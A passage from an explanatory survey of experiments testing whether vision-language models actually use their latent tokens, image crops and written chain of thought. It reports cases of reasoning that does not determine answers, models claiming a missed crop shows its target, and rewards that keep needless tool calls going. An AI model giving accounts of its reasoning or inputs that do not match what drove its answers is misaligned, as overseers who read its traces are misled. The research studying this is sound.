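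Viveiros and colleagues also tested whether any version did significantly better with its own latents than with every uninformative replacement. None did on VisCoT, V* or BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. The VisCoT result is the most informative because its 3,000 questions were enough to detect a 2.2-point drop when ILVR skipped its latents. V* has too few questions to rule out an effect of that size.

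Monet RL sometimes stopped before answering when its latents were altered, so Viveiros and colleagues added the opening words of a final answer and let the model complete them.

*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* reports similar results. When the researchers replaced every latent in Monet with the same vector, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 on HR-Bench 4K. They also tested Mirage, a system trained to plan safe routes around obstacles. Its second-stage version scored 77.0 percent normally and 76.2 percent with noise. Vectors close to zero made it repeat itself, and its score fell to 35.5 percent.

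### How one replacement can mislead

As explained earlier, Monet SFT's drop to 41 percent came from the disruption caused by the zeros, since the model did well when it skipped its latents. Skipping might therefore seem the better test. Viveiros and colleagues' results on other benchmarks show that it can mislead too:

| Benchmark | Own latents | Unrelated image | Noise | Zeros | Skipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
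| V* | 75 | 77 | 76 | 77 | 78 |
| BLINK | 60 | 59 | 57 | 50 | 57 |
| VisCoT | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 |
| GQA | 70 | 70 | 42 | 34 | 33 |

On GQA, a set of questions that take several reasoning steps, skipping the latents lowered accuracy by 37 points. Replacing them with zeros made no difference on V* but sharply lowered accuracy on two other benchmarks. Only substituting latents from an unrelated image kept accuracy within about a point of normal, or above it, on all four benchmarks. On GQA, the model apparently needs normal-looking latents but they can come from any image, which is a presence effect. Extra computing steps don't explain the effect, because noise and zeros fill as many positions.

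*CALR* (2026) reports a more extreme example in RoT, a system whose latents stand in for images of written reasoning. Deleting or randomising the latents lowered RoT's accuracy from 43 to 1 percent, but accuracy was 42 percent with latents from a different problem and 43 percent with a constant. Another system, DLR-SFT, stayed near 53 percent under all four changes. A deletion test alone would suggest that RoT's latents matter and DLR-SFT's don't, although neither system depends on what its latents contain.

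An experimenter should also check that the model uses the channel. ILVR scored 83.9 percent on GQA under every condition, but it produced latents in only 1.1 percent of runs, so there was almost nothing to replace.

### How generated latents collapse

The latents that these systems generate are surprisingly alike from one question to the next. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Viveiros and colleagues found these averages on VisCoT:

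| System | Similarity among generated latents | Similarity among oracle latents |
|---|---:|---:|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| LanteRn SFT | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Monet SFT | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In every system except Monet, the generated latents vary far less than the oracle latents, which Viveiros and colleagues call representation collapse. The generated latents also tend to differ from their targets. Among the oracle latents for 300 questions, the correct one was in the ten most similar to the generated latents at most 10 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent by chance.

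Collapse tends to get worse over a latent block, partly because each latent depends on the ones before it and errors build up. In LVR, this accumulated error seems to be a small part of the problem. When Viveiros and colleagues supplied oracle latents for the first six steps and let the model continue, the seventh latent's similarity to its target rose only from 0.43 to 0.48. Even the first generated latent had a similarity of just 0.48.

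Highly similar latents could still contain useful information, since small differences between vectors can matter. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* tested their content more directly, using 30 multiple-choice questions about image regions that Monet had already reasoned about. When given the latents in place of the image, Monet did worse than models that guessed from the question text. With the original image, it answered 76.67 percent correctly. The gap is large, although 30 questions is a small sample.

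Collapse can't fully explain why latents are idle. A vector that hardly changes can't carry much information about a particular image, but the more varied oracle latents didn't reliably help either. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo and colleagues also built a system, MVH, whose latents vary much more between questions, with an average similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for ILVR and Monet in the same study. Replacing the contents of MVH's latents still had little effect. Collapse can still be a separate obstacle. After Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on a puzzle where oracle latents did help, the model scored only slightly above chance with the latents it generated.

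### Separating the markers from the contents

Guo and colleagues divide a latent block into its markers, the slots between them, and its format (whether the block is present, where it appears and how long it is). They tested two versions each of MVH, ILVR and Monet, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Filling the slots with zeros, random vectors or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

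Guo and colleagues also tested whether the slots could serve as a memory of the image. MVH's supervised version scored 84.5 percent with the image and 22.8 percent with a blank one. When they kept the image blank but inserted latents saved from a run with the real image, it scored 27.6 percent. The latents therefore recovered 4.8 of the 61.7 points lost by blanking the image, or 7.8 percent. They treat this result as supporting evidence only, because few examples were suitable for the test.

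The markers had a much larger effect in some versions. Setting them to zero lowered average accuracy by 58.5 points in MVH's supervised version and 65.1 points in ILVR's first-stage version. Both of these versions then inserted one latent block after another in nearly every run on V*. ILVR's second-stage version and both versions of Monet lost at most 2 points.

These drops may reflect only disruption, so Guo and colleagues ran a second test. They took the questions a model answered correctly only with its latent block, then removed the slots but kept the markers. In most versions of MVH and ILVR, the markers alone preserved 78 to 100 percent of those correct answers.

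This shows that the slots were mostly unnecessary, but it may exaggerate how much the markers help. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the set contained 3,624 questions for MVH's supervised version, out of only 5,000 in the benchmark's validation set. The model must therefore have lost most of its correct answers when the whole block was removed. Models don't normally need latent tokens for this task, so removing a block the model had learned to expect probably broke the run, and the markers restored a familiar format. If the same thing happened on other benchmarks, much of the apparent gain from latents is recovery from an unfamiliar format.

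### Whether latents direct attention

Guo and colleagues also found that MVH and ILVR concentrate their attention on fewer parts of the image at latent positions than when writing the answer. Monet did this much less. Latents might therefore help by focusing the model's attention on parts of the image, even if they don't store visual information.

The causal evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about markers. Transplanting the attention pattern from latent positions affected the model, but the pattern was not reliably better than an equally narrow one aimed at random parts of the image, so the experiment doesn't show that latents direct attention to the right place.

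Attention to the latents is no better as a sign of their importance. In Viveiros and colleagues' study, LanteRn SFT's own latents received 0.24 percent of its attention while it generated the answer. When zeros replaced the latents, these contentless tokens received 1.43 percent, about six times as much, and accuracy hardly changed.

### What is left for latents to do

Guo and colleagues allow that latents may still provide timing, formatting or extra computation before the answer. On VisCoT, however, skipping every latent step lowered each version's score by no more than about two points, and increasing the number of slots in MVH from 4 to 20 changed average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Extra steps may matter more in long calculations. Viveiros and colleagues cite work on text-only models in which latents contributed more to mathematics than to logic.

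The effect of timing is harder to isolate. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the markers, some models repeated blocks. This shows that those models use markers to decide when to leave latent mode, but not that waiting improves the answer.

The format explanation has the best support, because RoT fails without its latents but still works when the same constant replaces them on every problem. An engineer could fill a block like this with fixed vectors to avoid the computation of generating new ones, but deleting the block would be a mistake.

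A model can also put the imagined picture into words. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* introduces CapImagine, which is trained to describe what a helper image would show. It scored 85.9 percent on V*, but only 22.5 percent after another model rewrote the descriptions to support a wrong answer. The paper concludes that text has a much stronger causal effect than latents. However, the comparison is uneven, like the earlier one between false text and misplaced crops, because only the text pointed to a wrong answer. A version of CapImagine trained with a single placeholder token instead of descriptions scored 82.7 percent, so the descriptions seem to add only about three points of accuracy, even though they can control the answer.

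None of this shows that latent tokens are idle in principle. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) presents a new training method, ReaLVR, and reports that the answer came to depend more on the latents it attends to most. The test replaces one latent, keeps the others fixed, and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

dependence = log P(answer, original latent) − log P(answer, replaced latent)

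A positive value means the original latent made the correct answer more likely. Unlike a comparison of accuracies, this measure can detect an influence too small to change the chosen answer.

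## Testing the written chain of thought

Mistakes that Liu and colleagues inserted into DeepEyes's written reasoning lowered its accuracy far more than misplaced crops did, so written text can evidently change an answer. But this doesn't show that the text a model writes for itself usually decides the answer, and tests of these two claims often give opposite results.

### The standard tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the standard set of tests. They used a text-only assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, mostly three to six sentences long, and edited them in four ways:

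- *Truncation.* They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer at once. If it already gave its final answer, the later sentences had not changed it.
- *Mistake insertion.* Another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model wrote the rest afresh.
- *Filler.* They replaced the whole chain of thought with rows of dots, to find out whether extra computing steps alone explain its benefit.
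- *Paraphrase.* Another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.

In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so the correct share of the population owning at least four is 7.2 percent. The inserted mistake changed 24 to 20, and the model then calculated 6 percent. Since 6 percent was not among the options, it chose 4.67 percent.

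To summarise the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the reasoning came before the edit. They then measured the area above the curve, which is 0 if the edit never changes the answer. Four of the benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | Area, truncation | Area, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
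| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning in algebra and hardly at all on easy science questions. In the LogiQA row, reasoning changed many answers without improving accuracy, so a small accuracy gain is poor evidence that the text doesn't affect the answer.

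Filler did not raise accuracy on any benchmark, and paraphrasing barely changed it. So for this model, the benefit of reasoning did not come from the extra computation alone or from the particular wording.

Model size also affected how often reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight benchmarks, it did so more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for the 175-billion-parameter model. A larger model can answer more questions without writing anything down, so its answers depend less on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues stress that they had no independent way to observe the model's internal reasoning, so they could not check any of these tests against it.

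### Removing the reasoning and contradicting it

On all eight benchmarks, mistakes changed answers more than truncation did. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model regenerated the rest of its reasoning after a mistake. But later studies found a similar and often larger gap.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares the effects of removing a model's reasoning and replacing it with incorrect reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Incorrect reasoning changed answers more often. On questions about anachronisms, where reasoning added least to accuracy, incorrect reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers. The paper distinguishes whether the answer exists before the reasoning from whether contrary reasoning can override that answer.

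Vision-language models show the same contrast. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested five models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. In one condition, they replaced the thinking with an empty remark, "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer." Across 25 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell in 12, by at most 2.25 points, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. But the models became less certain of their answers, so the thinking had an effect that accuracy alone doesn't show.

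In another condition, the thinking began with a statement favouring a randomly chosen wrong option. Accuracy dropped substantially, and for two models the probability of the correct option fell close to zero. Adding "but I think" after the false statement restored much of that probability, which suggests the models could still work out the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues also found that many of the answers that stayed correct followed thinking that had reached a different answer. A model can therefore give a correct final answer despite false text in its trace, without first correcting that text.

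Four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy than the open ones. However, the researchers couldn't write directly into these models' thinking, so they had to use the prompt to ask them to begin with the false reasoning. The difference may partly reflect how each model treats a user's instructions.

### Resampling one step

Removing a whole chain of thought can't show which sentence mattered. To test a single sentence, an experimenter can restart the model many times from just before it. Macar and colleagues compare the final answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a sentence of different meaning:

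importance = D_KL[p(answers after a different sentence) ‖ p(answers after the original)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions diverge. The comparison leaves out restarts that produce nearly the same sentence as the original. *Thought Anchors* (2025) explains that at some points the context largely determines what the model writes next, so most restarts produce near-copies, which don't test the sentence's effect.

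A step can also be necessary without changing the expected answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. If the model reaches the correct answer from whatever point it restarts, no single step improves its chances, even if the solution needs that step. Resampling would therefore show no effect, because it tests whether a step changed the likely answer. Truncation might give a very different result, because it tests whether the model needed to write any more, and a model that must answer halfway through can't write the missing steps.

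### One false statement at the start of the thinking

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested whether models use an image to correct false text in their own thinking. They built 3,000 items: 1,000 questions about natural scenes from GQA, 1,000 about charts, and 1,000 maths problems presented as images. Ten open reasoning models with 7 to 35 billion parameters answered each question under four conditions:

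- with nothing inserted
- with a neutral opening, "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question"
- with a true statement, such as "The tennis player's shorts are black"
- with a false statement, such as "The tennis player's shorts are blue"

The inserted sentence came first in the chain of thought, and the model wrote the rest. Each false statement implied a specific wrong answer. A model "recovers" if it still gives the correct answer, and "adopts" the statement if it gives the implied wrong one. The capable set included only questions that the model also answered correctly after the true statement.

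The table shows results on each model's capable set:

| Model | Scenes, neutral opening | Scenes, recovery | Charts, recovery | Maths, recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-4-26B | 96.2% | 84.0% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 92.0% | 64.7% | 80.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 96.5% | 59.0% | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 93.8% | 57.8% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 92.9% | 57.2% | 87.7% | 69.0% |
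| Qwen3.5-35B | 94.8% | 54.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.5% | 46.0% | 56.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.5% | 39.0% | 57.4% | 84.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 94.3% | 19.8% | 40.9% | 61.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 94.2% | 16.2% | 38.7% | 50.7% |
| Mean | 94.3% | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |

The neutral opening and ordinary variation between runs together accounted for a drop of under 6 points on scenes. The false statement lowered the score by about 44 more points, and the models adopted it 46.0 percent of the time.

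Uncertainty about the image does not explain this. On scene questions where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.99, recovery averaged only 47.5 percent. On the 544 scene questions that all ten models could answer unaided, it averaged 56.5 percent.

### Checking against text instead of the image

Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with the image replaced by a written version of the evidence. They used a description of several sentences for scenes, the data table for charts, and the original problem for maths. The description of the tennis player mentions the black shorts along with a blue racket grip and a blue windscreen, so the model still has to find the relevant detail.

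On scene questions that the models could answer in both forms, recovery rose from 50 percent with the image to 86 percent with text. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 40 to 95 percent. The increase was smaller for charts, from 69 to 79 percent, and for maths, from 78 to 87 percent. Qwen3.6-35B, however, recovered more often with images than with text on both scenes and charts.

The descriptions explain part of the difference. Their writers had not seen the questions, so some left out the fact needed to answer, and the researchers added it in a short clause. In a sample of 500 items, the gap between text and image was 48.7 points for the 110 descriptions with an added clause and 30.5 points for the others. An added clause probably makes the fact easier to notice, but most of the gap remains in descriptions without one.

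The models often reject a false sentence in their written chain of thought when another sentence contradicts it, but less often when only the picture does.

### Subject, phrasing, placement and size

Lyu and colleagues suggest that a false number in a chart or an equation is easier to detect because it leads to an odd result and clashes with a printed value, while in a scene, blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. How directly the false statement answers the question probably matters too. On scenes, it usually gives the wrong answer outright. On charts and in maths, it changes one quantity, and the model often has several steps left in which to detect the error.

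Adding "Looking at the image" before the false statement made recovery less likely. On a larger sample of 500 items per subject, recovery fell by an average of 12 points on scenes and 24 points in maths. Presenting the statement as a condition given by the problem had mixed effects on scenes, lowering recovery by 40.4 points for InternVL3.5-8B but raising it by 37.6 points for Kimi-VL-A3B.

*Placement.* Moving the false sentence from the thinking to the user's prompt changed recovery on scenes in opposite directions:

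| Model | False statement in the thinking | False statement in the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 16.9% | 63.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15.1% | 61.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 83.6% | 37.4% |

So the model that best resisted false thoughts was one of the more easily misled by a false prompt. The mean over all ten models rose only from 47.1 to 51.5 percent, so it would have hidden this effect if reported alone. These results also confirm that Zhao and colleagues' commercial models, which received the false reasoning through the prompt, were given a different test from the open ones.

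In the Qwen3.5 family, recovery on scenes rose with model size, from 14 percent at 2 billion parameters to 37 percent at both 4 and 9 billion and 50 percent at 35 billion. Accuracy without an inserted statement levelled off at 4 billion. Size does not predict recovery well across families. MiMo-VL-7B recovered far more often than ERNIE-4.5-VL, which has 28 billion parameters.

### Attending to the object without checking the claim

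Lyu and colleagues found little evidence that models adopt a false statement because they stop attending to the image. In nine of twelve combinations of model and subject, they found no clear difference in attention to the image between runs that adopted the statement and runs that recovered. MiMo-VL-7B's attention was 3.9 times as dense on the object in question as on the rest of the image in runs that adopted the statement, and 3.8 times as dense in runs that recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 1.5 and 3.1, so attention may matter more in some models.

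Strengthening attention to the image changed recovery by between −2.7 and +4.7 points in two models. This supports the earlier conclusion that a model's attention to an image is weak evidence that the model uses it.

Runs that ended in the false answer almost never mentioned a conflict with the image in their written text. But more than half of the runs that recovered didn't mention one either, so the lack of a mention isn't enough to tell whether the image had any influence.

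The thinking usually determined the final answer, but not always. In 2,914 of the 24,451 runs with a false statement, the thinking explicitly settled on the false answer. About a quarter of these (742 runs) still gave the correct answer at the end. Only 22 runs went from the correct answer in the thinking to the false one at the end.

Adding the prompt "Let me check this condition against the image" raised recovery on scenes by 2 to 15 points for all ten models, but it also made some models treat true statements as doubtful. Fine-tuning on examples of recovery worked better than the prompt.

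### Early commitment and answer inertia

Other experiments, however, suggest that much of what models write has no effect because they have already settled on an answer. For *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues followed 18 models as they reasoned about images. Twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions in general, and six were specially trained in long reasoning. After each step, the researchers appended "Answer:" and read the probability the model gave each option.

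Runs that ended correctly diverged early from runs that ended incorrectly. In both groups, later steps mostly raised the probability of the answer the model already favoured. The researchers call this answer inertia.

They also recorded the step at which a model first favoured its final answer and never changed it again, with step 0 meaning before any reasoning. With no limit on the length of the reasoning, the averages were:

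| Model | Training | Correct final answers | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Instruction-tuned | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Reasoning-trained | 4.78 | 2.90 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Reasoning-trained | 2.00 | 2.31 |

For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, at least half of the correct answers were in place at step 0, while for the reasoning-trained version, the median correct answer was in place at step 6. Some early commitment is due to chance, since a random first guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

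In the truncation tests on MathVerse, the reasoning-trained models' accuracy rose steadily as they kept more of their reasoning, while the instruction-tuned models' accuracy changed little. On ScienceQA, an easier set of science questions with pictures, accuracy started high and stayed high for most models.

Counts from the text-dominant version of *MathVerse* show how much the two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B depended on their reasoning. There were 436 problems:

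| Version | Right before reasoning | Right after reasoning | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction-tuned | 272 | 338 | 96 | 30 |
| Reasoning-trained | 127 | 307 | 185 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned version's answer before reasoning was wrong on 28 percent of the questions it ultimately got right, compared with 60 percent for the reasoning-trained version. Inertia therefore poorly describes how the reasoning-trained version reached most of its correct answers here.

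The two versions corrected nearly the same share of their initial errors, 59 and 60 percent. They differed mainly when they had to answer immediately, where the reasoning-trained version did little better than guessing. It may have lost the ability to answer directly, or the unfamiliar format may have disrupted it. When the whole problem was in the image, the two versions had much closer shares of correct answers that appeared only after reasoning, 58 and 64 percent.

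### Rationales that seem to make no difference

Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa, in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, start from the observation that models can ignore their own rationales, the reasoning they write before answering. They had two Gemma-3 models write a rationale for each GQA question, then replaced it with one written for a different image and question. They also ran both conditions without the image:

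| What the model received with the question | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Image | 40.00% | 45.34% |
| Image and its own rationale | 41.08% | 41.76% |
| Image and an unrelated rationale | 41.88% | 41.75% |
| Its own rationale | 40.15% | 37.87% |
| An unrelated rationale | 7.40% | 16.21% |

Replacing the rationale changed accuracy by less than one point when the image was present. Without the image, replacing the rationale lowered accuracy by 33 points for the smaller model and 22 for the larger.

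The last two rows suggest that the rationale is redundant with the image, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore what their rationales contain. Treating the unrelated rationale as no rationale gives an interaction term of about −34 points for the smaller model and −22 for the larger. The rationale can supply most of the answers, but the image already supplies them. The term may be somewhat exaggerated, because an unrelated rationale could mislead a model that has no image to check it against.

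Whether the text is redundant depends on how hard the problem is. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained a small text-only model on maths problems paired with solutions to other problems. None of the reasoning it wrote was valid, yet it answered 82 percent of problems in its training range correctly. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 20 percent of those with fifteen, where always answering zero would have scored about 15 percent. A model trained on valid solutions solved 98.8 percent of the fifteen-operation problems.

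### How text can steer an answer and still be idle

Two of these experiments used GQA questions, and their results seem to conflict. An unrelated rationale changed Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 0.01 points, while one false sentence made the models in Lyu and colleagues' experiment give the wrong answer on half the questions they could solve.

Both the models and the inserted text differed. A rationale about another picture usually supports no particular answer to the question, so the model can still use the image, whereas a false statement about the shorts supports a specific answer. Replacing the rationale tests whether the model needs its text, while inserting a false statement tests whether text can override the other evidence. A model that has already identified the shorts as black from the image may not need its text, but may still change its answer if a sentence says they are blue. This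 is clearest on the near-certain questions, where the models had strong evidence for the right answer but often abandoned it.

On questions a model can solve, its own reasoning will usually state the correct fact, and the model would often have given the same answer without that reasoning. The 46 percent adoption rate therefore does not estimate how often a model's own text determines its answer.

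The inserted sentence also differs from the model's own text in origin and position. Macar and colleagues found that sentences inserted into existing reasoning had almost no effect. Lyu and colleagues put their sentence first, so no earlier reasoning contradicted it, and it directly concerned the fact in question. These differences may explain its large effect.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* uses an edit that stays closer to the model's own reasoning. The navigation model writes its reasoning about the scene, and the experimenter then reverses only the direction in the conclusion, for example from left to right. The edited text stays plausible, but the model could still copy the word "right" without following the reasoning behind it.

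### A test of the model's own text

A better test would use only sentences that the model writes itself. For the tennis question, the experimenter would stop the model just before it first states the colour of the shorts and record its most likely answer at that point. The model would then continue from there many times, sometimes writing "black" and sometimes, by chance, another colour. The experimenter would compare the final answers that follow each colour.

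Because every run has the same opening, only the randomness of sampling decides which sentence comes next. The comparison is therefore a randomised experiment, without any text from outside. There are three informative results:

| Favoured answer before the sentence | Answer after the model's own false sentence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Already correct | Stays correct | The sentence is idle or redundant |
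| Already correct | Becomes wrong | The sentence is normally redundant but can override the image |
| Undecided | Follows the sentence | The sentence carries the answer |

Repeating the test without the image would show whether a sentence is idle or redundant. Existing results suggest that the pattern in the middle row is common for simple questions about scenes, and the pattern in the last row is common for reasoning-trained models on harder maths. Like other resampling tests, this one works best on questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

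*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) offers a complementary method that inserts no false text. It runs the model with and without a chain of thought, then copies internal states from the second run into the positions where the first run has its reasoning. The effect is the loss in the answer's log-probability:

drop = max(0, log P(answer, original run) − log P(answer, altered run))

If the drop is large, the answer depended on the states at those positions. The formula counts every increase in probability as zero, so random disturbance alone can produce a positive average. As a control, the paper therefore makes the same change at randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. The copied states may still be unlike anything the model normally has at those positions, which is the problem Grant and colleagues describe.

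### Instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

The *MathVerse* results suggest that reasoning-trained models need their written text more than other models do, at least when the problem is mostly in words. These studies don't establish that reasoning-trained models are also easier to mislead, because Lyu and colleagues tested only reasoning models, and all five models that Zhao and colleagues gave false thoughts had been trained with reinforcement learning.

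The closest comparison is Shi and colleagues' image swap, which lowered accuracy much more in the reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-VL-32B than in the ordinary version. This is consistent with the reasoning-trained model relying more on its written reasoning. But that model probably also wrote longer reasoning that stated more of the relevant facts, so the amount of text may explain some of the difference.

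A direct test would put the same false statement at the start of the reasoning in both versions, using questions that both can answer and a neutral sentence as the control. Repeating the test with long and short reasoning would show whether the difference comes from the training or the length of the text.

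## Why training leaves a channel idle, and how to make it matter

Researchers have proposed three explanations for idle channels. The channel may repeat information the model already has. Training may reward a correct answer or a tool call whether or not the model uses the result. Or the channel's content may be so poor early in training that the model learns to ignore it. Experiments directly support the first explanation, while the other two remain hypotheses.

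### When the channel repeats the image

The helper images for latent tokens are usually crops of the original photograph, so during training the model can find everything in them in the photograph itself. The latent tokens contain only a compressed version. Viveiros and colleagues suspected that a model therefore has no reason to use such tokens.

They first tested whether the tokens make the training task easier. They trained one version of LanteRn with latents computed from the correct crop, and another with empty placeholder tokens that took up the same number of steps. Both versions answered 79 percent of held-out questions correctly.

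They then repeated the training with the relevant region of each input image masked. They still computed the latents from the unmasked crop, so only the latents contained the evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Tokens | Ordinary images | Masked images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct latents | 79 | 75 |
| Latents from an unrelated image | 78 | 61 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 |
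| Version trained with placeholders | 79 | 59 |

Correct latents made no difference with ordinary images but added 14 to 16 points with masked images. In the placeholder versions, masking the region lowered the score by 20 points, so the correct latents restored about four fifths of the loss. Viveiros and colleagues attribute the remainder to detail lost in compression.

This is the strongest test of the redundancy explanation because the training method stayed the same and only the availability of the evidence changed. But the task is artificial. A model can't generate latents that describe something it can't see, so the researchers had to supply the correct ones.

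A second experiment used Tetris-like shapes. Shape B is a rotated copy of shape A, and the model has to apply the same rotation to shape C and choose the result from four options. The helper image demonstrates the rotation, which the model could work out from the input but not simply copy from it. On 400 test questions, the results were:

| Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Correct latents | 86% |
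| The model's own latents | 33% |
| Latents from another question's helper image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Version trained with placeholders | 34% |

Guessing would score 25 percent. The model clearly relied on latents, but the ones it produced were no more useful than placeholders. *CALR* requires both that the answer depend on the latents and that the latents contain the reasoning needed to solve the problem. Training on rotations met only the first requirement, because the model could not yet fill the latents with useful content.

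Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, propose a similar explanation for crops. They repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model at several points. Its accuracy on V* without the zoom tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, so it needed crops for fewer questions. Meanwhile, its descriptions of the crops became less accurate. When a crop missed the target, the model's output still described the target as visible 51.7 percent of the time early in training and 100 percent of the time at the end. The two trends fit the explanation, but they don't establish that one caused the other.

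### Rewards for correct answers and tool calls

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that models leave crops idle because reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reads the crop or ignores it. Needless calls also bring no penalty if the run ends correctly.

A simplified model of training in Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, shows why such calls can persist. For a single question, let I be the share of runs that call a tool, C the accuracy of those runs, and D the accuracy of runs without a call. Under a reward for correct answers alone:

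rate of change of I = I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

If the tool is redundant, C equals D and the share of runs that call it doesn't change. Adding a bonus b for each run that calls a tool would change the last factor to C + b − D. Calls would then become more common even if the tool did nothing or slightly lowered accuracy.

One of Hu and colleagues' models kept calling tools often, even though they gave it almost no net benefit. It had learned from example traces in which each tool-using run made a single call. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of test questions on which it called a tool from 67.7 to 75.0 percent. Turning the tools on raised its final accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, or about one question in 6,431. Gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others, so this doesn't show that the tool results were idle.

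Liu and colleagues blame rewards given for including a crop, regardless of its content. They trained the same starting model with several rewards. With a "curiosity" reward, which encourages the model to request crops, the share of crops with enough information to answer the question fell sharply.

This comes close to the experiment that Wang and colleagues say would test their hypothesis, in which matched training runs differ only in the reward. But Liu and colleagues compared the runs on accuracy, crop quality, crop size and number of calls, not on how much the answers depended on the crops. The result supports the claim that a reward for presence can produce poor crops, but not yet the claim that it makes a model ignore good ones.

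*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* offers a related hypothesis about latent tokens. In the standard method, reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the written tokens and treats the latents as fixed. A correct answer therefore gives the model no direct signal about what its latents should have contained.

### Poor content early in training

Liu and colleagues also suggest that models may learn to ignore crops early in training, before they can use them well. A model that answers correctly from text at that stage is rewarded and may keep relying on text later. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

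Other results show that a channel can become idle even when its content is good, and that poor content doesn't always make a channel idle. LanteRn received correct latents throughout its first stage of training, yet its answers didn't depend on them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on questions chosen to need zooming. The zoom tool initially lowered the model's accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 68.8 to 62.4 percent, but by the end of training it raised accuracy from 71.5 to 77.3 percent.

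Poor training before reinforcement learning can also make a model largely stop calling a tool. Hu and colleagues trained another model on traces with at least four calls in each tool-using run. Before reinforcement learning, turning the tools on lowered its accuracy by 20 points. After reinforcement learning, the share of questions on which it called tools fell from 50.6 percent to 5.4 percent. The equation predicts this drop when C is lower than D, but calling tools less often is different from calling them and ignoring the results.

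A direct test would give one model correct crops early in training and its own crops later, and compare it with a model that received its own crops throughout.

### Rewarding sufficient and minimal crops

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to reward crops for their content. The total reward for a run is:

reward = accuracy + format + α × sufficiency × minimality

The first two terms are the usual rewards for a correct answer and the required format, and α sets the weight of the new term. Sufficiency is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 if it can't. Minimality compares the run with the others that the model generated for the same question:

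minimality = average number of image tokens from crops / number in this run

Suppose the average is 400 tokens. A run whose crops add 200 tokens has a minimality of 2, and one whose crops add 800 has a minimality of 0.5. Because the formula multiplies sufficiency by minimality, a small crop increases the reward only if it is also sufficient. Without minimality, a model could pass the sufficiency test by requesting the whole image. When Liu and colleagues left minimality out, the crops became very large, sometimes covering the entire image, and training became unstable.

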